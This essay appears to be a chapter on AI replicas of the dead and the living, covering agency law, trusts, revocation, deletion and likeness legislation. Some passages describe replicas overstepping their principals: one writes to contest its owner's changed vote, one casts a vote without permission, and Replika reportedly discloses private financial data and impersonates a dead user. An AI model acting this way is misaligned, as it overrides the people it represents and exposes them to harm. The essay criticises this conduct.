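An accurate replica might not have suited the family either. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism* quotes Lamm's claim that, according to numerous witnesses, Pelkey's last words were a challenge to fight. Volny.centrum.cz's *Sestra nechala AI mluvit hlasem mrtvého bratra u soudu* reports that the text messages prosecutors withheld from the first trial could have supported the claim of self-defence. A faithful replica would have to include a man's temper as well as his faith. A relative writing a tribute can leave the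 temper out, and a judge who knows that she wrote it will allow for that.

More modestly, an expert could use a model to estimate what Pelkey would have wanted, and report the estimate with its error rate and the messages it was based on. The defence could challenge all of this. The estimate would then be evidence about Pelkey and would not be presented as his own words. Even so, the messages would probably help a judge more than the estimate, because people can see how old a real message is and how much can be concluded from it, as Marchegiani argues in the case of patients.

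The ruling is narrow because it concerns a criminal sentence, where a defendant has a right to a fair hearing. A family that watches the same video at home and finds it comforting violates nobody's rights. Wales's 14-year-old son thanked her afterwards and said he had needed to hear from his uncle one last time.

### The people around a deadbot

Most deadbots are made for use at home, but they too can affect people who never asked for them. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three parties. The data donor is the person whose data go into the deadbot. The data recipient holds those data after the death, such as a daughter who inherits her father's laptop. The service interactant is whoever deals with the finished deadbot. A daughter who builds a deadbot of her father and talks to it is both recipient and interactant. In the Arizona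 courtroom, Pelkey was the donor and Wales the recipient. The interactants included the judge and Horcasitas, who had no say in whether to watch.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want consent from both the data donor and the people who will talk to the deadbot. One of their invented scenarios shows why the donor's consent isn't enough. An elderly father secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a deadbot of himself, hoping to comfort his two adult children. After the funeral, one of them ignores the deadbot and gets a stream of messages in their father's voice. The other talks to it until she is exhausted, then feels guilty about wanting to stop. They can't suspend the deadbot because their father signed a contract. He was entitled to offer his own data, but his agreement didn't show that his children wanted the conversations.

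In another scenario, a woman makes a deadbot of her grandmother, who never agreed to it. When the woman mentions a recipe, the deadbot recommends a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. She trusts the voice because of who her grandmother was, and an advertiser is paying the deadbot's supplier to use that trust. A family that asks a deadbot about money has more to lose than someone ordering dinner.

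Morris and Brubaker distinguish generative ghosts that people make of themselves from those that others make of them, which is often a rough guide to whether the dead person consented. They also distinguish a "reincarnation", which speaks as the dead person, from a "representation", which speaks about them. The Pelkey figure was a reincarnation. A representation would have said that Pelkey believed in forgiveness, and the judge could have asked what that claim was based on.

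In the study by Manning and colleagues, the bereaved people who tried both versions cared more about whether a version felt emotionally right than about whether it was accurate. That is a sensible priority for someone who wants comfort, but it makes a mourner's feeling of "that's just like him" poor evidence of what he would have decided, since a general-purpose model could produce that feeling from a few sentences. When Wales sat down after the video, another of her brothers hugged her and told her it was what Chris would have said. He may well have been right, but he was judging a script written by someone who had known Chris all his life.

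The study was small, and the answers had no real consequences. It can't show whether participants would have followed a deadbot's advice about selling property, or how they would have reacted if it had given a sibling different advice.

### What happens to authority at death

An agent acts under the principal's control, and a dead principal cannot give instructions or dismiss the agent. Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal's death therefore ends the agent's actual authority as soon as the agent has notice of it. A durable power of attorney stays in force if a stroke incapacitates the principal, but it also ends at death. If Ines died, Clara would lose her power to make decisions for her mother, and the replica would lose its permission to answer routine messages. An executor, usually someone named in the will, would take charge of the estate, pay the debts and pass on what was left.

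A human agent normally stops acting for someone when she hears that the person has died. Software carries on until somebody switches it off or tells it about the death, and it can't have notice in the way a person can. Suppose Ines's replica was allowed to arrange repairs and books a plumber a week after her funeral. If the plumber hasn't heard that she is dead, he may be able to claim his fee from her estate, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority for people who have no reason to know that the actual authority has ended. An executor therefore needs to find out quickly which accounts a replica can use.

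Agency law lets a few powers survive the death of the person who granted them. For example, a borrower can give a lender the power to sell the borrower's car if the loan goes unpaid, and the lender keeps that power after the borrower dies. The exception exists to protect the lender's own interest in getting paid. A replica has no such interest, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

People who want to control property after death normally use a will or a trust. A will must meet formal requirements. In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires a written document and a signature, which the person must make or acknowledge in front of two witnesses present at the same time. Many American states have similar rules. These requirements help to prove that the document is genuine and that its maker meant it to take effect and was not just thinking aloud. They also make it harder for a relative to pressure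 the maker in private.

Some courts can excuse a failure to follow the formalities. In 2017 a judge in Queensland, Australia, accepted an unsent text message as a will. A man had typed it on his phone shortly before he died, leaving his house and savings to his brother and nephew and ending with the words "my will". The judge excused the missing signatures and witnesses, but the man had composed the message himself and meant it to dispose of his property. Ines neither composed the sentence her replica produced after she died nor meant it to dispose of her property, so the ruling gives Clara's brother little support for relying on it.

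### A deadbot tells the heirs to sell the house

Suppose Ines's will leaves a house in her home village to her children, Clara and Rui, in equal shares. Clara wants to keep it for the summers, but Rui needs money. They ask Ines's replica, which answers, "Sell the house, and don't fall out over it." Rui says their mother has decided.

Ines used her power over the house when she signed the will, and once the executor has settled the estate, the house belongs to her children. If she had told them in hospital what her replica tells them now, it would have been a wish they could weigh against their own. Even a flawless replica could at most tell them what she would have wished, and the decision would still be theirs.

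A court can block even a properly signed instruction about a house. In *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975), a Missouri woman's will ordered her executor to demolish her home. The house was worth 40,000 dollars, and demolishing it would have left her estate about 650 dollars. The neighbours sued, and an appeals court stopped the demolition. The judges reasoned that living owners seldom do such things, since they want to enjoy their property, but that nothing similar restrains someone whose orders take effect after death. Ines's replica would also lose nothing by a sale, because it won't miss the summers or need the money.

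The children may still find the replica's answer useful, depending on what it is based on. If Ines once wrote to her sister that she would rather see the house sold than have her children fight over it, Rui should find that email and show it to Clara. If Clara remembers her mother saying the opposite, she can tell Rui, and he can judge how well she remembers. If the replica has nothing from Ines on the subject, its answer is probably the advice the underlying model would give any quarrelling family. The children can test this by starting a new conversation and asking why the house should stay in the family. If the replica argues just as warmly for keeping it, they have learned little about their mother.

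They should also notice who asked the question and how. "Mum, shouldn't we just sell?" is worded to encourage a yes. If the answer is yes, Rui can present what he wants as obedience, and Clara has to argue against her mother's voice. A supplier that earns commission from estate agents would also have a reason to favour a sale, much like the company in the recipe scenario.

Clara and Rui are free to follow the advice anyway. They could even agree beforehand to do whatever the replica recommends, as they could agree to toss a coin. If that agreement binds them, it is because they made it with each other. An executor deciding whether to sell before the estate is settled has less freedom. He is handling other people's property, so he would need a better reason to sell than the replica's answer.

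### A founder's replica chooses the grants

The case is much stronger when the person consented before dying. Suppose Viktor Lind, who made his fortune from hearing aids, puts 20 million dollars into a charitable trust for people with hearing loss. He then spends two years on a replica of himself. He compares his choices with the replica's on 300 old grant applications and corrects its record where they differ. The deed that sets up the trust directs the trustees to fund whatever the replica selects after his death. Everyone who applies will know how the system works.

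Lind has consented, the replica has one narrow task, and there is evidence that it does the task as he would. None of this makes the replica his agent after he dies, because his death ends the agency. Any power it has after that must come from the trust deed. A trust can survive its founder because he has already given the money to the trustees, who own it but must use it for the purpose he set.

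Trustees with a choice to make must exercise their own judgement. In the English case *Turner v Turner* (1983), a man set up a family trust with relatives as trustees. Over the years he gave them documents distributing the trust's property, and they signed without realising they had any say. The judge set the distributions aside, although the founder was alive and nobody doubted that the documents expressed what he wanted. If his own instructions could not replace the trustees' judgement, a perfect prediction of those instructions couldn't either.

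Lind's lawyers would answer that his deed gives the trustees no choice, so they have no judgement to exercise. Founders can restrict their trustees. A deed might require them to divide the income each year among the three clinics that treat the most patients. Anyone can check those numbers by counting, but the replica's selection could depend on the model version, the order of the applications and how somebody summarised them. If the trustees ran it twice and it picked different clinics, the deed would not settle which to fund. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce a direction like this.

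Lind could also try to give the power to someone outside the board. Several American states have adopted the Uniform Directed Trust Act, which lets a deed appoint a "trust director" whose instructions the trustees must normally follow. The replica can't be a director, because a director must be a person or an organisation and owes much the same duties as a trustee, and the replica can't owe duties to anybody. Lind could appoint the company that runs the replica, but the company would be responsible for each grant and could not excuse a bad one by saying that the replica had chosen it. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a charitable trust delegate tasks such as carrying out decisions they have already made, but it gives them no general power to delegate the choice of whom to fund.

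A safer arrangement would treat the replica as a letter of wishes, which many founders leave to explain their hopes to their trustees without binding them. Unlike a written letter, Lind's replica could respond to new applications. The trustees could rank the applications themselves, then look at the replica's ranking and write down their reasons whenever they departed from it.

This gives Lind less than he asked for, and he had a good reason to ask. Once a founder can no longer object, trustees can drift from his purposes towards causes that they or their friends prefer. Written reasons would make the drift easier to spot, and regulators or courts can act against trustees who ignore the trust's purpose. Regulators and courts are less likely to act when trustees stay within the purpose but make choices that Lind would have disliked. To prevent such choices, he would have to write narrower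 rules while he was alive.

### Old choices and new ones

Lind may complain that this treats him worse than people who make wills, whose wishes courts enforce after they die. One answer is that a will carries out a choice somebody made while alive. When the executor gives Clara half the house, he is doing what Ines decided and signed. Lind never chose to fund a laboratory that was founded ten years after his death, so respect for his choices gives the trustees no obvious reason to follow his replica's decision to fund it.

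Lind's best reply is that he did make a choice, because he chose the procedure, like the buyers who toss a coin for a flat. People can also use wills to commit themselves to results they can't foresee. Someone can leave money to "my grandchildren living at my death" without knowing who they will be, or let her executor choose which charities will benefit. Judges sometimes make new choices for the dead. When a charity's purpose becomes impossible, for example because the disease it was fighting has disappeared, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose. Lawyers call this cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible".

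So wills and trusts don't only enforce choices that the dead made in detail, and we can't rely on a simple distinction between old choices and new ones. But in each of these examples, either a fact settles the result or someone who can be held accountable decides it. Anyone can find out which grandchildren are alive. An executor who gives the money to his own sham charity can end up in court, and a judge who redirects a charity's funds has to explain why. Lind's advance consent would give the trustees some reason to follow the replica's selection, but it wouldn't make anyone accountable for a bad grant, which is a good reason to keep the trustees in charge.

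His consent also had a safeguard that disappears when he dies. While he was correcting the replica, he could see its mistakes and could have abandoned the project at any time. He may have been so comfortable with it partly for that reason. After his death the procedure runs without the only person who could say that it was no longer choosing as he would. (Other people may be able to suspend or delete it, under rules that vary from place to place.)

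A dead man's replica is in one respect easier to keep accurate than a living patient's, because he will never change his mind again. But the world will keep changing. Suppose a cheap cure makes most hearing aids unnecessary 20 years after Lind's death. A replica fixed at the time he died would still recommend hearing-aid clinics. A replica updated with the news might recommend the cure, or closing the foundation, but it would have to predict how 20 more years would have changed him. The trustees could not check that prediction against anything he said or did, because he did not live through those years.

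His consent therefore carries most weight for applications like the 300 he judged himself, in the first years after his death. He could write these limits into the deed, so that the replica advises only on hearing clinics and only for ten years, and the trustees decide everything else without it. The time limit is especially important for a charity, because many legal systems restrict how long a dead person can tie up property for private beneficiaries but generally let a charitable trust last forever.

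## Who can correct, suspend or delete a replica

Different people may hold the powers to correct a replica, delete it or ignore its output. While Viktor Lind was alive, he could correct his replica or abandon the project. After his death, his trustees can ignore its rankings, but they may be unable to change or delete it because the company that runs it controls the software.

### Four powers over a replica

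Suppose Ines comes home on Sunday and reads in the newspaper that she opposes the sale. She can overrule that one statement by telling the reporter it wasn't hers. She needs a log of what the replica sent and to whom, because she can't disown a message she doesn't know about. Overruling the statement doesn't change the replica, which may give the next reporter the same answer.

To prevent that, she has to correct the replica by changing either its record of her or the model itself. She might add a dated note that she is undecided about the courtyard.

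Revocation ends the replica's authority to act for her. Somebody has to cancel the passwords, access keys and permissions that connect it to her email and the cooperative's voting system. A suspension does the same temporarily. Either way, the replica can still tell her granddaughter about the flood, because it doesn't need authority to tell a story.

Deletion destroys the replica, including the profile, the archive, the cloned voice, any model trained on the person's data, and the backups. Deletion may not stop tasks the replica has already started. If the replica has sent a booking program a request for a train seat, the program may still reserve it.

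Correcting, suspending or deleting a replica does not undo what it has already done, and whether the cooperative will count the vote again depends on its rules. Deletion can make a past act harder to challenge. The log is Ines's best evidence that the replica voted without permission, and it may be lost when the replica is deleted. She should therefore revoke the replica's authority first, then save the log, and delete the replica last.

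### Why a trained model is harder to correct

If the replica uses a retrieval archive, Ines can find the old email about the ground lease and remove it. The software must also remove the list of numbers that represents the email, any summary it wrote from the email, and any of the replica's messages that repeat what the email said. She can then ask the replica about the lease again to check that the answer has changed.

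Fine-tuning leaves no passage to remove, because each training example slightly changes a very large number of the model's internal values, called weights, and every weight is affected by many examples. The weights that make the replica oppose the sale also help it to spell and to sound like Ines when it writes about her garden.

The most reliable remedy is to go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the email. That is usually affordable for a model trained on one person's archive. If a company has mixed her emails into the training data of a general model that millions of people use, retraining it for her sake would cost far too much.

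Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers. Maini, Feng and colleagues tested several in *TOFU* (2024). They trained models on the profiles of 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some of the profiles, but none of the methods worked well. Newer methods may do better. A supplier can also add a filter that blocks answers about the lease, but this only hides what the model has learnt.

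Even completely removing one email might not change the replica's opinion, because the model could reach the same answer from other emails or from what people like Ines usually think. Adding a new statement from her, dated and marked as more important than older material, often works better than removing the old email. It also keeps a record of the earlier opinion, in case Clara later needs to know when her mother changed her mind.

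### Revocation step by step

Suppose Ines had let the replica arrange repairs and sell her old furniture, and on Sunday she decides to end this. She first has to decide what to revoke, since she might stop the sales but leave the repairs, and she should say when the change takes effect. Under agency law, a principal can normally withdraw an agent's actual authority at any time. If she had promised a human agent a fixed term, she could still dismiss him but might owe him compensation. A replica has no claim to compensation, though its supplier may be owed the rest of the subscription.

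Ines then has to prove her identity to the supplier, and the supplier has to cut the replica's access. A human agent's actual authority ends when he has notice that the principal has withdrawn it. But telling the replica isn't enough, because it might lose the message or fail to follow it.

Next, Ines has to tell the people who rely on the replica. The plumber and the furniture dealer have dealt with it before, and its apparent authority can continue until they have reason to know that it has ended. Ines can find them in the log and write to each of them. For people who haven't dealt with the replica yet, the supplier could publish its current status, much as a bank tells a shop's card terminal whether a card is still valid. This helps only if they check the status before each deal and the replica can't change it.

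The last step is to deal with what the replica has already started. A wardrobe it sold on Friday stays sold. If it has offered a table to somebody who hasn't replied, Ines can normally withdraw the offer, provided the withdrawal arrives before he accepts. The plumber it booked for Tuesday has a contract, so she has to honour the booking or cancel under the contract's terms. Cutting off the replica's access without checking these could leave goods with a deposit paid and nobody to collect them. The supplier should therefore give her a list of everything unfinished.

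### Proving who is the original

Ines may find it harder than she expects to prove who she is. Suppose she lost her phone on the mountain, and the supplier asks for the name of her first school and a sample of her voice. The replica has ten years of her email and a copy of her voice, so a thief who controls it could pass this test, and Ines might fail it because she is tired and hoarse. Worth reports that the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris raised a related risk at a panel on AI afterlives, in which a hacker questions a grandfather's replica for the family details that unlock his accounts.

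The supplier should instead ask for something that the replica's data can't reproduce. Ines could use a physical security key, show her passport to an employee, or have her identity confirmed by two people she named in advance who know her by sight.

The supplier should require more proof for requests that would do more harm if wrongly granted. If it wrongly suspends a replica, Ines has to answer her own email for a few days. If it wrongly restores one, she could lose her savings, and if it wrongly deletes one, nobody may be able to rebuild it. So it makes sense to let Ines or any of several named people suspend the replica on modest evidence, but to require strong evidence for restoring or deleting it. Rui might abuse this by suspending his mother's replica to stop it from voting against his wishes. To limit such abuse, the supplier could tell Ines and the other named people about a suspension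 at once, and end it if nobody confirms it.

Chatbot companies seem poorly prepared for such requests. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes preliminary tests of how two chatbots respond to requests about dead users. ChatGPT referred formal requests to OpenAI and declined to impersonate the dead person, but it indicated that someone with access to the account could delete the account's history without any check that the user had died. Replika, a companion chatbot, reported having no reliable way to verify a death, disclosed sensitive personal and financial information, and agreed to impersonate the dead user. A chatbot can be wrong about its company's procedures, but disclosing private information is a failure whatever those procedures are.

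### A replica that disagrees with its principal

Suppose Ines tells the chair that she now supports the sale, and the replica, which still has access to her email, writes to him that this doesn't sound like her. The replica may be right about what she thought last year, but Ines is deciding how to vote, not predicting her vote. As long as she is competent, her decision prevails, and the replica should have no way to contest a revocation or restore its own access.

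A replica's disagreement with the person it represents can still be a useful warning. If a man claiming to work for Ines's bank has spent a week persuading her to sell her house, and her replica predicts that she would never sell, Clara has a reason to call her mother. The call might expose a fraud. If Ines has simply changed her mind, Clara can argue with her, but the replica's prediction gives nobody the right to stop the sale.

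The case is harder when someone wants an earlier decision to bind her later. A woman who has periods of mania might instruct her replica to refuse large purchases during them, even if she insists. Some legal systems recognise similar advance arrangements in psychiatric care. But a person, such as a doctor, should judge whether she has lost the capacity to decide for herself. If the replica made that judgement, it could treat every attempt to dismiss it as a symptom of mania.

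### Who holds each power

The table mainly covers American and English law and includes other countries where their law differs. "No clear rule" means lawmakers have not addressed the point for replicas, so the answer depends on general law or on the supplier.

| Principal's situation | Overrule an output | Correct the record or model | Revoke authority | Delete the replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
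| Competent | Principal | Principal, where data laws apply. No clear rule on retraining | Principal | Principal, through data laws or the contract |
| Lost capacity | Holder of a durable power, or a guardian | The same person, if their powers extend to it. No clear rule on replicas | The same person | No clear rule unless the principal left instructions |
| Died with instructions | Executor, for estate business | Person named in the instructions. No clear rule on whether the supplier must obey | Already ended by death; executor tells others | Person named in the instructions. No clear rule on whether the supplier must obey |
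| Died without instructions | Executor or administrator, for estate business | Supplier, under its terms; close relatives in China | Already ended by death; executor or administrator tells others | Supplier, under its terms; close relatives in China |
| Left the employer that built the clone | Employer, for company business; former employee, for statements presented as hers | Employer; former employee for her personal data, where data laws apply | Employer | Depends on the contract. No clear rule without one |
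| Sold a licence | Depends on the contract; creator can disown commitments she never authorised | Depends on the contract | Creator, for any mandate to make commitments | Depends on the contract. No clear rule if it omits the point |

If Ruth Amsel leaves the garden furniture company, the company still controls her clone's authority to approve spending, because the company was always the principal. But an employee who asks the clone a question may think Ruth still endorses its answers. The company should at least remove her name and face from the clone, or get her agreement to keep them.

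Ruth's contract may already contain that agreement. California's AB 2602 makes some contract clauses about replicas unenforceable when the replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the law is ambiguous. On one reading, a clause is enforceable only if it reasonably specifies the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the person. The plain wording appears to require only one of these, so a vague clause might survive if she had a lawyer. The law covers only new performances from 1 January 2025 onwards, according to Skadden's *California Enacts Host of AI-Related Bills Designed To Protect Individuals* (2024).

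When a creator has sold a licence, such as the one reported for Khaby Lame's twin, the right to use the likeness and the power to make commitments on the creator's behalf can end at different times. The creator can normally withdraw the authority to agree to sponsorships, though doing so may breach the contract. Even then, the buyer may still have the right to show the twin's face until the licence expires.

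### What current laws cover

Most laws about digital replicas protect likeness, meaning a recognisable face or voice. Other laws give people rights over data. None of the laws below settles whether a replica's vote, contract or choice of treatment counts as the principal's own decision.

Since 1 January 2025, California's likeness law AB 1836 has required the rights holder's consent to make or distribute a replica of a dead "personality" in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording. CDAS's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* gives the penalty as $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The state's older rule on using dead people's names and photographs to sell things applies for 70 years after death, according to Plural Policy's *Use of likeness* (2024).

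New York has had a likeness law for dead performers since May 2021. The law firm MSK reports that amendments took effect on 11 December 2025. Previously, a film-maker could avoid liability by stating in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), removes that defence and requires some online services to take down an unauthorised replica after a notice from the rights holder. The rights pass by will, even when the will doesn't mention them. A singer who leaves "everything else" to a cousin may therefore give him control of her replica without having thought about it. Contracts she signed remain valid.

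Since 2022, Louisiana has allowed people to block unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity, including through replicas, for 50 years after that person's death (Bartholomew, *A Right to Be Left Dead*, 2024).

Congress has not passed the NO FAKES bill, which would give everyone, famous or not, a national right over their voice and visual likeness. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that a Senate committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, but the House committee had not yet taken it up. Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, is among those pressing for a vote, according to TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*.

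The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the text the committee approved, would let a living adult license her likeness for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. The right would last ten years after her death, and her heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they kept using her likeness publicly. When a licence ended, a singer could stop new performances by her replica, but recordings and videos already made under the licence could stay in use on the same terms.

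The bill also has a procedure for removing replicas from online platforms. The platform takes the material down after a complaint. If the person who posted it files a counter-notice, the platform restores it unless a lawsuit follows within 14 days. Donaldson reports a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false counter-notice. The deadline protects lawful parody, but it puts pressure on a complainant who can't afford a lawyer.

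Denmark's government introduced its likeness bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026, the day Euronews published *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Parliament finished its first reading on 22 October and sent the bill to a committee, according to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier plans had it starting on 31 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), and then on 1 July, according to a draft reported by the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026).

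The Danish bill would ban people from publishing realistic imitations of someone's appearance, voice or movements without consent during that person's life and for 50 years after their death. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*, the publisher would have to prove consent, and the person could withdraw it for future publication, although a contract might limit their right to do so. The bill would not cover every replica that a family makes and uses in private.

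In all these likeness laws, the rules on realistic imitations do not cover a replica that only writes, because it has no face or voice. Such a replica can still send emails, cast votes and accept offers. Rules on using a name to sell products may cover a text chatbot of a famous person, but are unlikely to cover one of Ines.

Data laws could fill part of this gap. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law let living people ask companies to correct or delete their personal data. Van Kempen and colleagues point out that such rights generally end at death. There are exceptions such as Denmark, which applies its data protection rules for ten years after a person dies.

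Most US states have adopted RUFADAA, a model law on access to digital assets by fiduciaries, who are people such as executors or guardians that manage another person's affairs. Peacock's *When the Dead Text Back* describes the law's three levels. A choice the user made with the platform's own tool, such as naming a friend to manage her account, comes first. If she made no such choice, her will or power of attorney decides. If neither exists, the platform's terms of service apply. The law governs access to data and doesn't require a platform to offer permanent deletion. An executor can usually reach digital money more easily than the contents of emails.

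Several Chinese rules apply to lifelike AI avatars, which are usually called digital humans in China. Under the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name or image. Since November 2021, the Personal Information Protection Law has let close relatives inspect, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have also had to prompt users to get separate consent from the person shown, which a dead person can't give. The 2021 laws give Chinese relatives clearer powers than most American families have, but relatives may disagree with each other, and their interests may not match what the dead person wanted.

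The legal scholar Leah Plunkett called this area of law "deeply unsettled terrain" at a Harvard event in October 2026 (O’Grady, 2026, *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*).

### The chatbot of Jennifer Crecente

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert about a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters to talk to. The chatbot used her name and yearbook photograph, and nobody had asked the family. Her uncle protested publicly, and the company removed the chatbot for breaking its policy on impersonation.

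The family got the chatbot removed only because the father happened to find it and the company chose to enforce its own policy. Correcting the chatbot's answers would not have helped, because the family objected to its existence. Revocation would not have helped either, because the chatbot had no authority that could be revoked. Some conversation data may have remained after the removal, since van Kempen and colleagues note that Character.AI can keep some of it for legal or safety reasons, with no clear time limit.

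Many of the newer laws would have made little difference. A chatbot that answers in text beside a genuine photograph does not count as a computer-generated likeness under the NO FAKES bill. New York's law would not have applied to someone who lived in Texas. Her father could not have used a data law that protects only living people. In China, as a close relative, he could probably have asked the company to delete her name and photograph.

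Her case also differs from a widow privately building a deadbot of her husband, because a stranger made this chatbot and offered it to the public, and no mourner depended on it. It is hard to think of an interest that would outweigh the father's request. A parody of a politician would be different, which is why the likeness laws make exceptions for satire and criticism.

### Deletion rights, wills and inherited data

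In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, the legal scholar Victoria Haneman (2025) proposes that lawmakers regulate the data used to make replicas. The dead would have a right to deletion, which a fiduciary would exercise for them. Peacock adds that the proposal has a twelve-month time limit, meant to balance the dead person's interests against society's. Haneman thinks existing law probably deals well enough with commercial replicas. In 2024, for example, the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued a podcast over an AI-generated comedy special, and according to Worth, the settlement three months later permanently barred the makers from using his image, voice or likeness.

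The proposal covers text replicas, which the likeness laws miss, and doesn't require a court to decide which imitations are acceptable speech. But data have usually spread before a person dies. If Clara deletes her mother's mailbox, everyone who received the emails still has them, and a replica already trained on them may retain their contents. A stranger needed only a name and a photograph to make the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente. The time limit would also have been a problem for her family. If the twelve months ran from her death, their right would have expired in 2007, long before anyone could make such a chatbot.

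A clause in a will can express a wish more exactly. Ines could write that her family may keep her replica for stories, that it must never give financial advice, and that Clara should delete it after five years. This would guide Clara and might persuade the supplier. But a will mainly disposes of property, and it probably couldn't bind a supplier that has its own contract or a stranger who has her old emails. Peacock notes that most Americans die without a will, and that people with lower incomes, women and Black Americans are less likely to have one. Ines would do better to put the same instructions in her contract with the supplier, so that the company has agreed to them, and to refer to them in her will.

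Van Kempen and colleagues suggest three principles for chatbot companies. The first requires companies to verifiably delete a user's data after death or inactivity, and to remove the data's influence on the model. The second lets named heirs control, sell or delete the data, and the third limits use to purposes to which the person consented. Verification is useful because an heir otherwise has to trust the company. But companies can't yet reliably remove one person's influence from a large trained model without retraining it. The principles can also conflict, since an heir who may sell the data has a reason not to delete them. And a user who has been inactive for two years may be in hospital, so inactivity should lead to a suspension and an attempt to reach her before any deletion.

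### Retirement and the interests of mourners

Someone who has talked to a replica of her dead grandmother every evening may want it gone but be unable to bring herself to delete it. According to the University of Cambridge, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest dignified ways to retire deadbots, possibly including a digital funeral. They also want services to let people end contact with a deadbot in a way that provides emotional closure. Worth reports that no current platform offers such a funeral.

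A ceremony might help the granddaughter, but that doesn't settle who may hold one. Suppose Ines dies, Rui can't bear the replica's messages, and Clara talks to it every week. Rui should be able to end his own contact immediately, without Clara's agreement. Whether to delete the replica for both of them should normally depend on Ines's instructions, if she left any. If she didn't, waiting some months before deleting it would be a reasonable precaution, because deletion is permanent and somebody may regret it, while the delay would do Rui little harm once the messages have stopped.

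Mourners can have an interest in deleting a replica or in keeping it. Worth mentions that Zelda Williams has repeatedly asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. Another mourner may lose her main comfort when a replica disappears. This is a strong reason to let her keep family photographs and recordings, and some reason to keep a private replica that the dead person accepted. It is a much weaker reason to keep one that the dead person had clearly refused. It is no reason to let a replica keep managing a bank account, because the replica can comfort her without doing that.

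Children may need somebody to intervene sooner. In a third scenario by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a dying woman leaves her eight-year-old son a deadbot of herself. It helps at first, but its answers later suggest that he will soon meet her in person. The surviving parent should be able to suspend it that day, even if the mother paid for it and meant well. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend age restrictions, but they think it would be unworkable to ban deadbots of people who never consented.

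### The supplier's power to change or end the service

A family may have every right in the table and still depend on the company that runs the replica. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told the panel Worth covered that the company is always a third party in a conversation with a dead person's replica. Morris, who also works at DeepMind, imagined a company that learns how attached a customer is to her grandfather's replica, then demands $5,000 a month to keep it. Gabriel calls the worst result a "second death", in which the family loses the person again because the company closes or changes its terms.

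The supplier may also use the contract to claim ownership of the replica's output or reserve the right to reuse it, as Potter (2026) warns in *An ‘AI afterlife’ is now a real option*. It is also unclear what the bereaved could do if the replica gradually became less like the person. Australians have little legal recourse, because their law recognises no general right to control the use of one's own voice or image.

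A fairer contract would fix the price or limit increases, name the people who may suspend or cancel the service, and promise several months' notice before the company closes it or replaces the model. It would also let the family download the original recordings and letters, which are worth keeping even if no other company can run the replica. If the replica has authority to act, the company should list the replica's unfinished business before switching it off, as it would if that authority were revoked.

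The family could also ask for a copy of the replica itself, to run on their own computer or to leave with an independent firm in case the supplier fails. That would protect Clara from a price rise. But if Ines's instructions require deletion, someone must find and destroy every copy, and a supplier can confirm only that it has deleted its own. Ines should therefore decide while she is alive whether she would rather risk the replica being lost too early or surviving too long.
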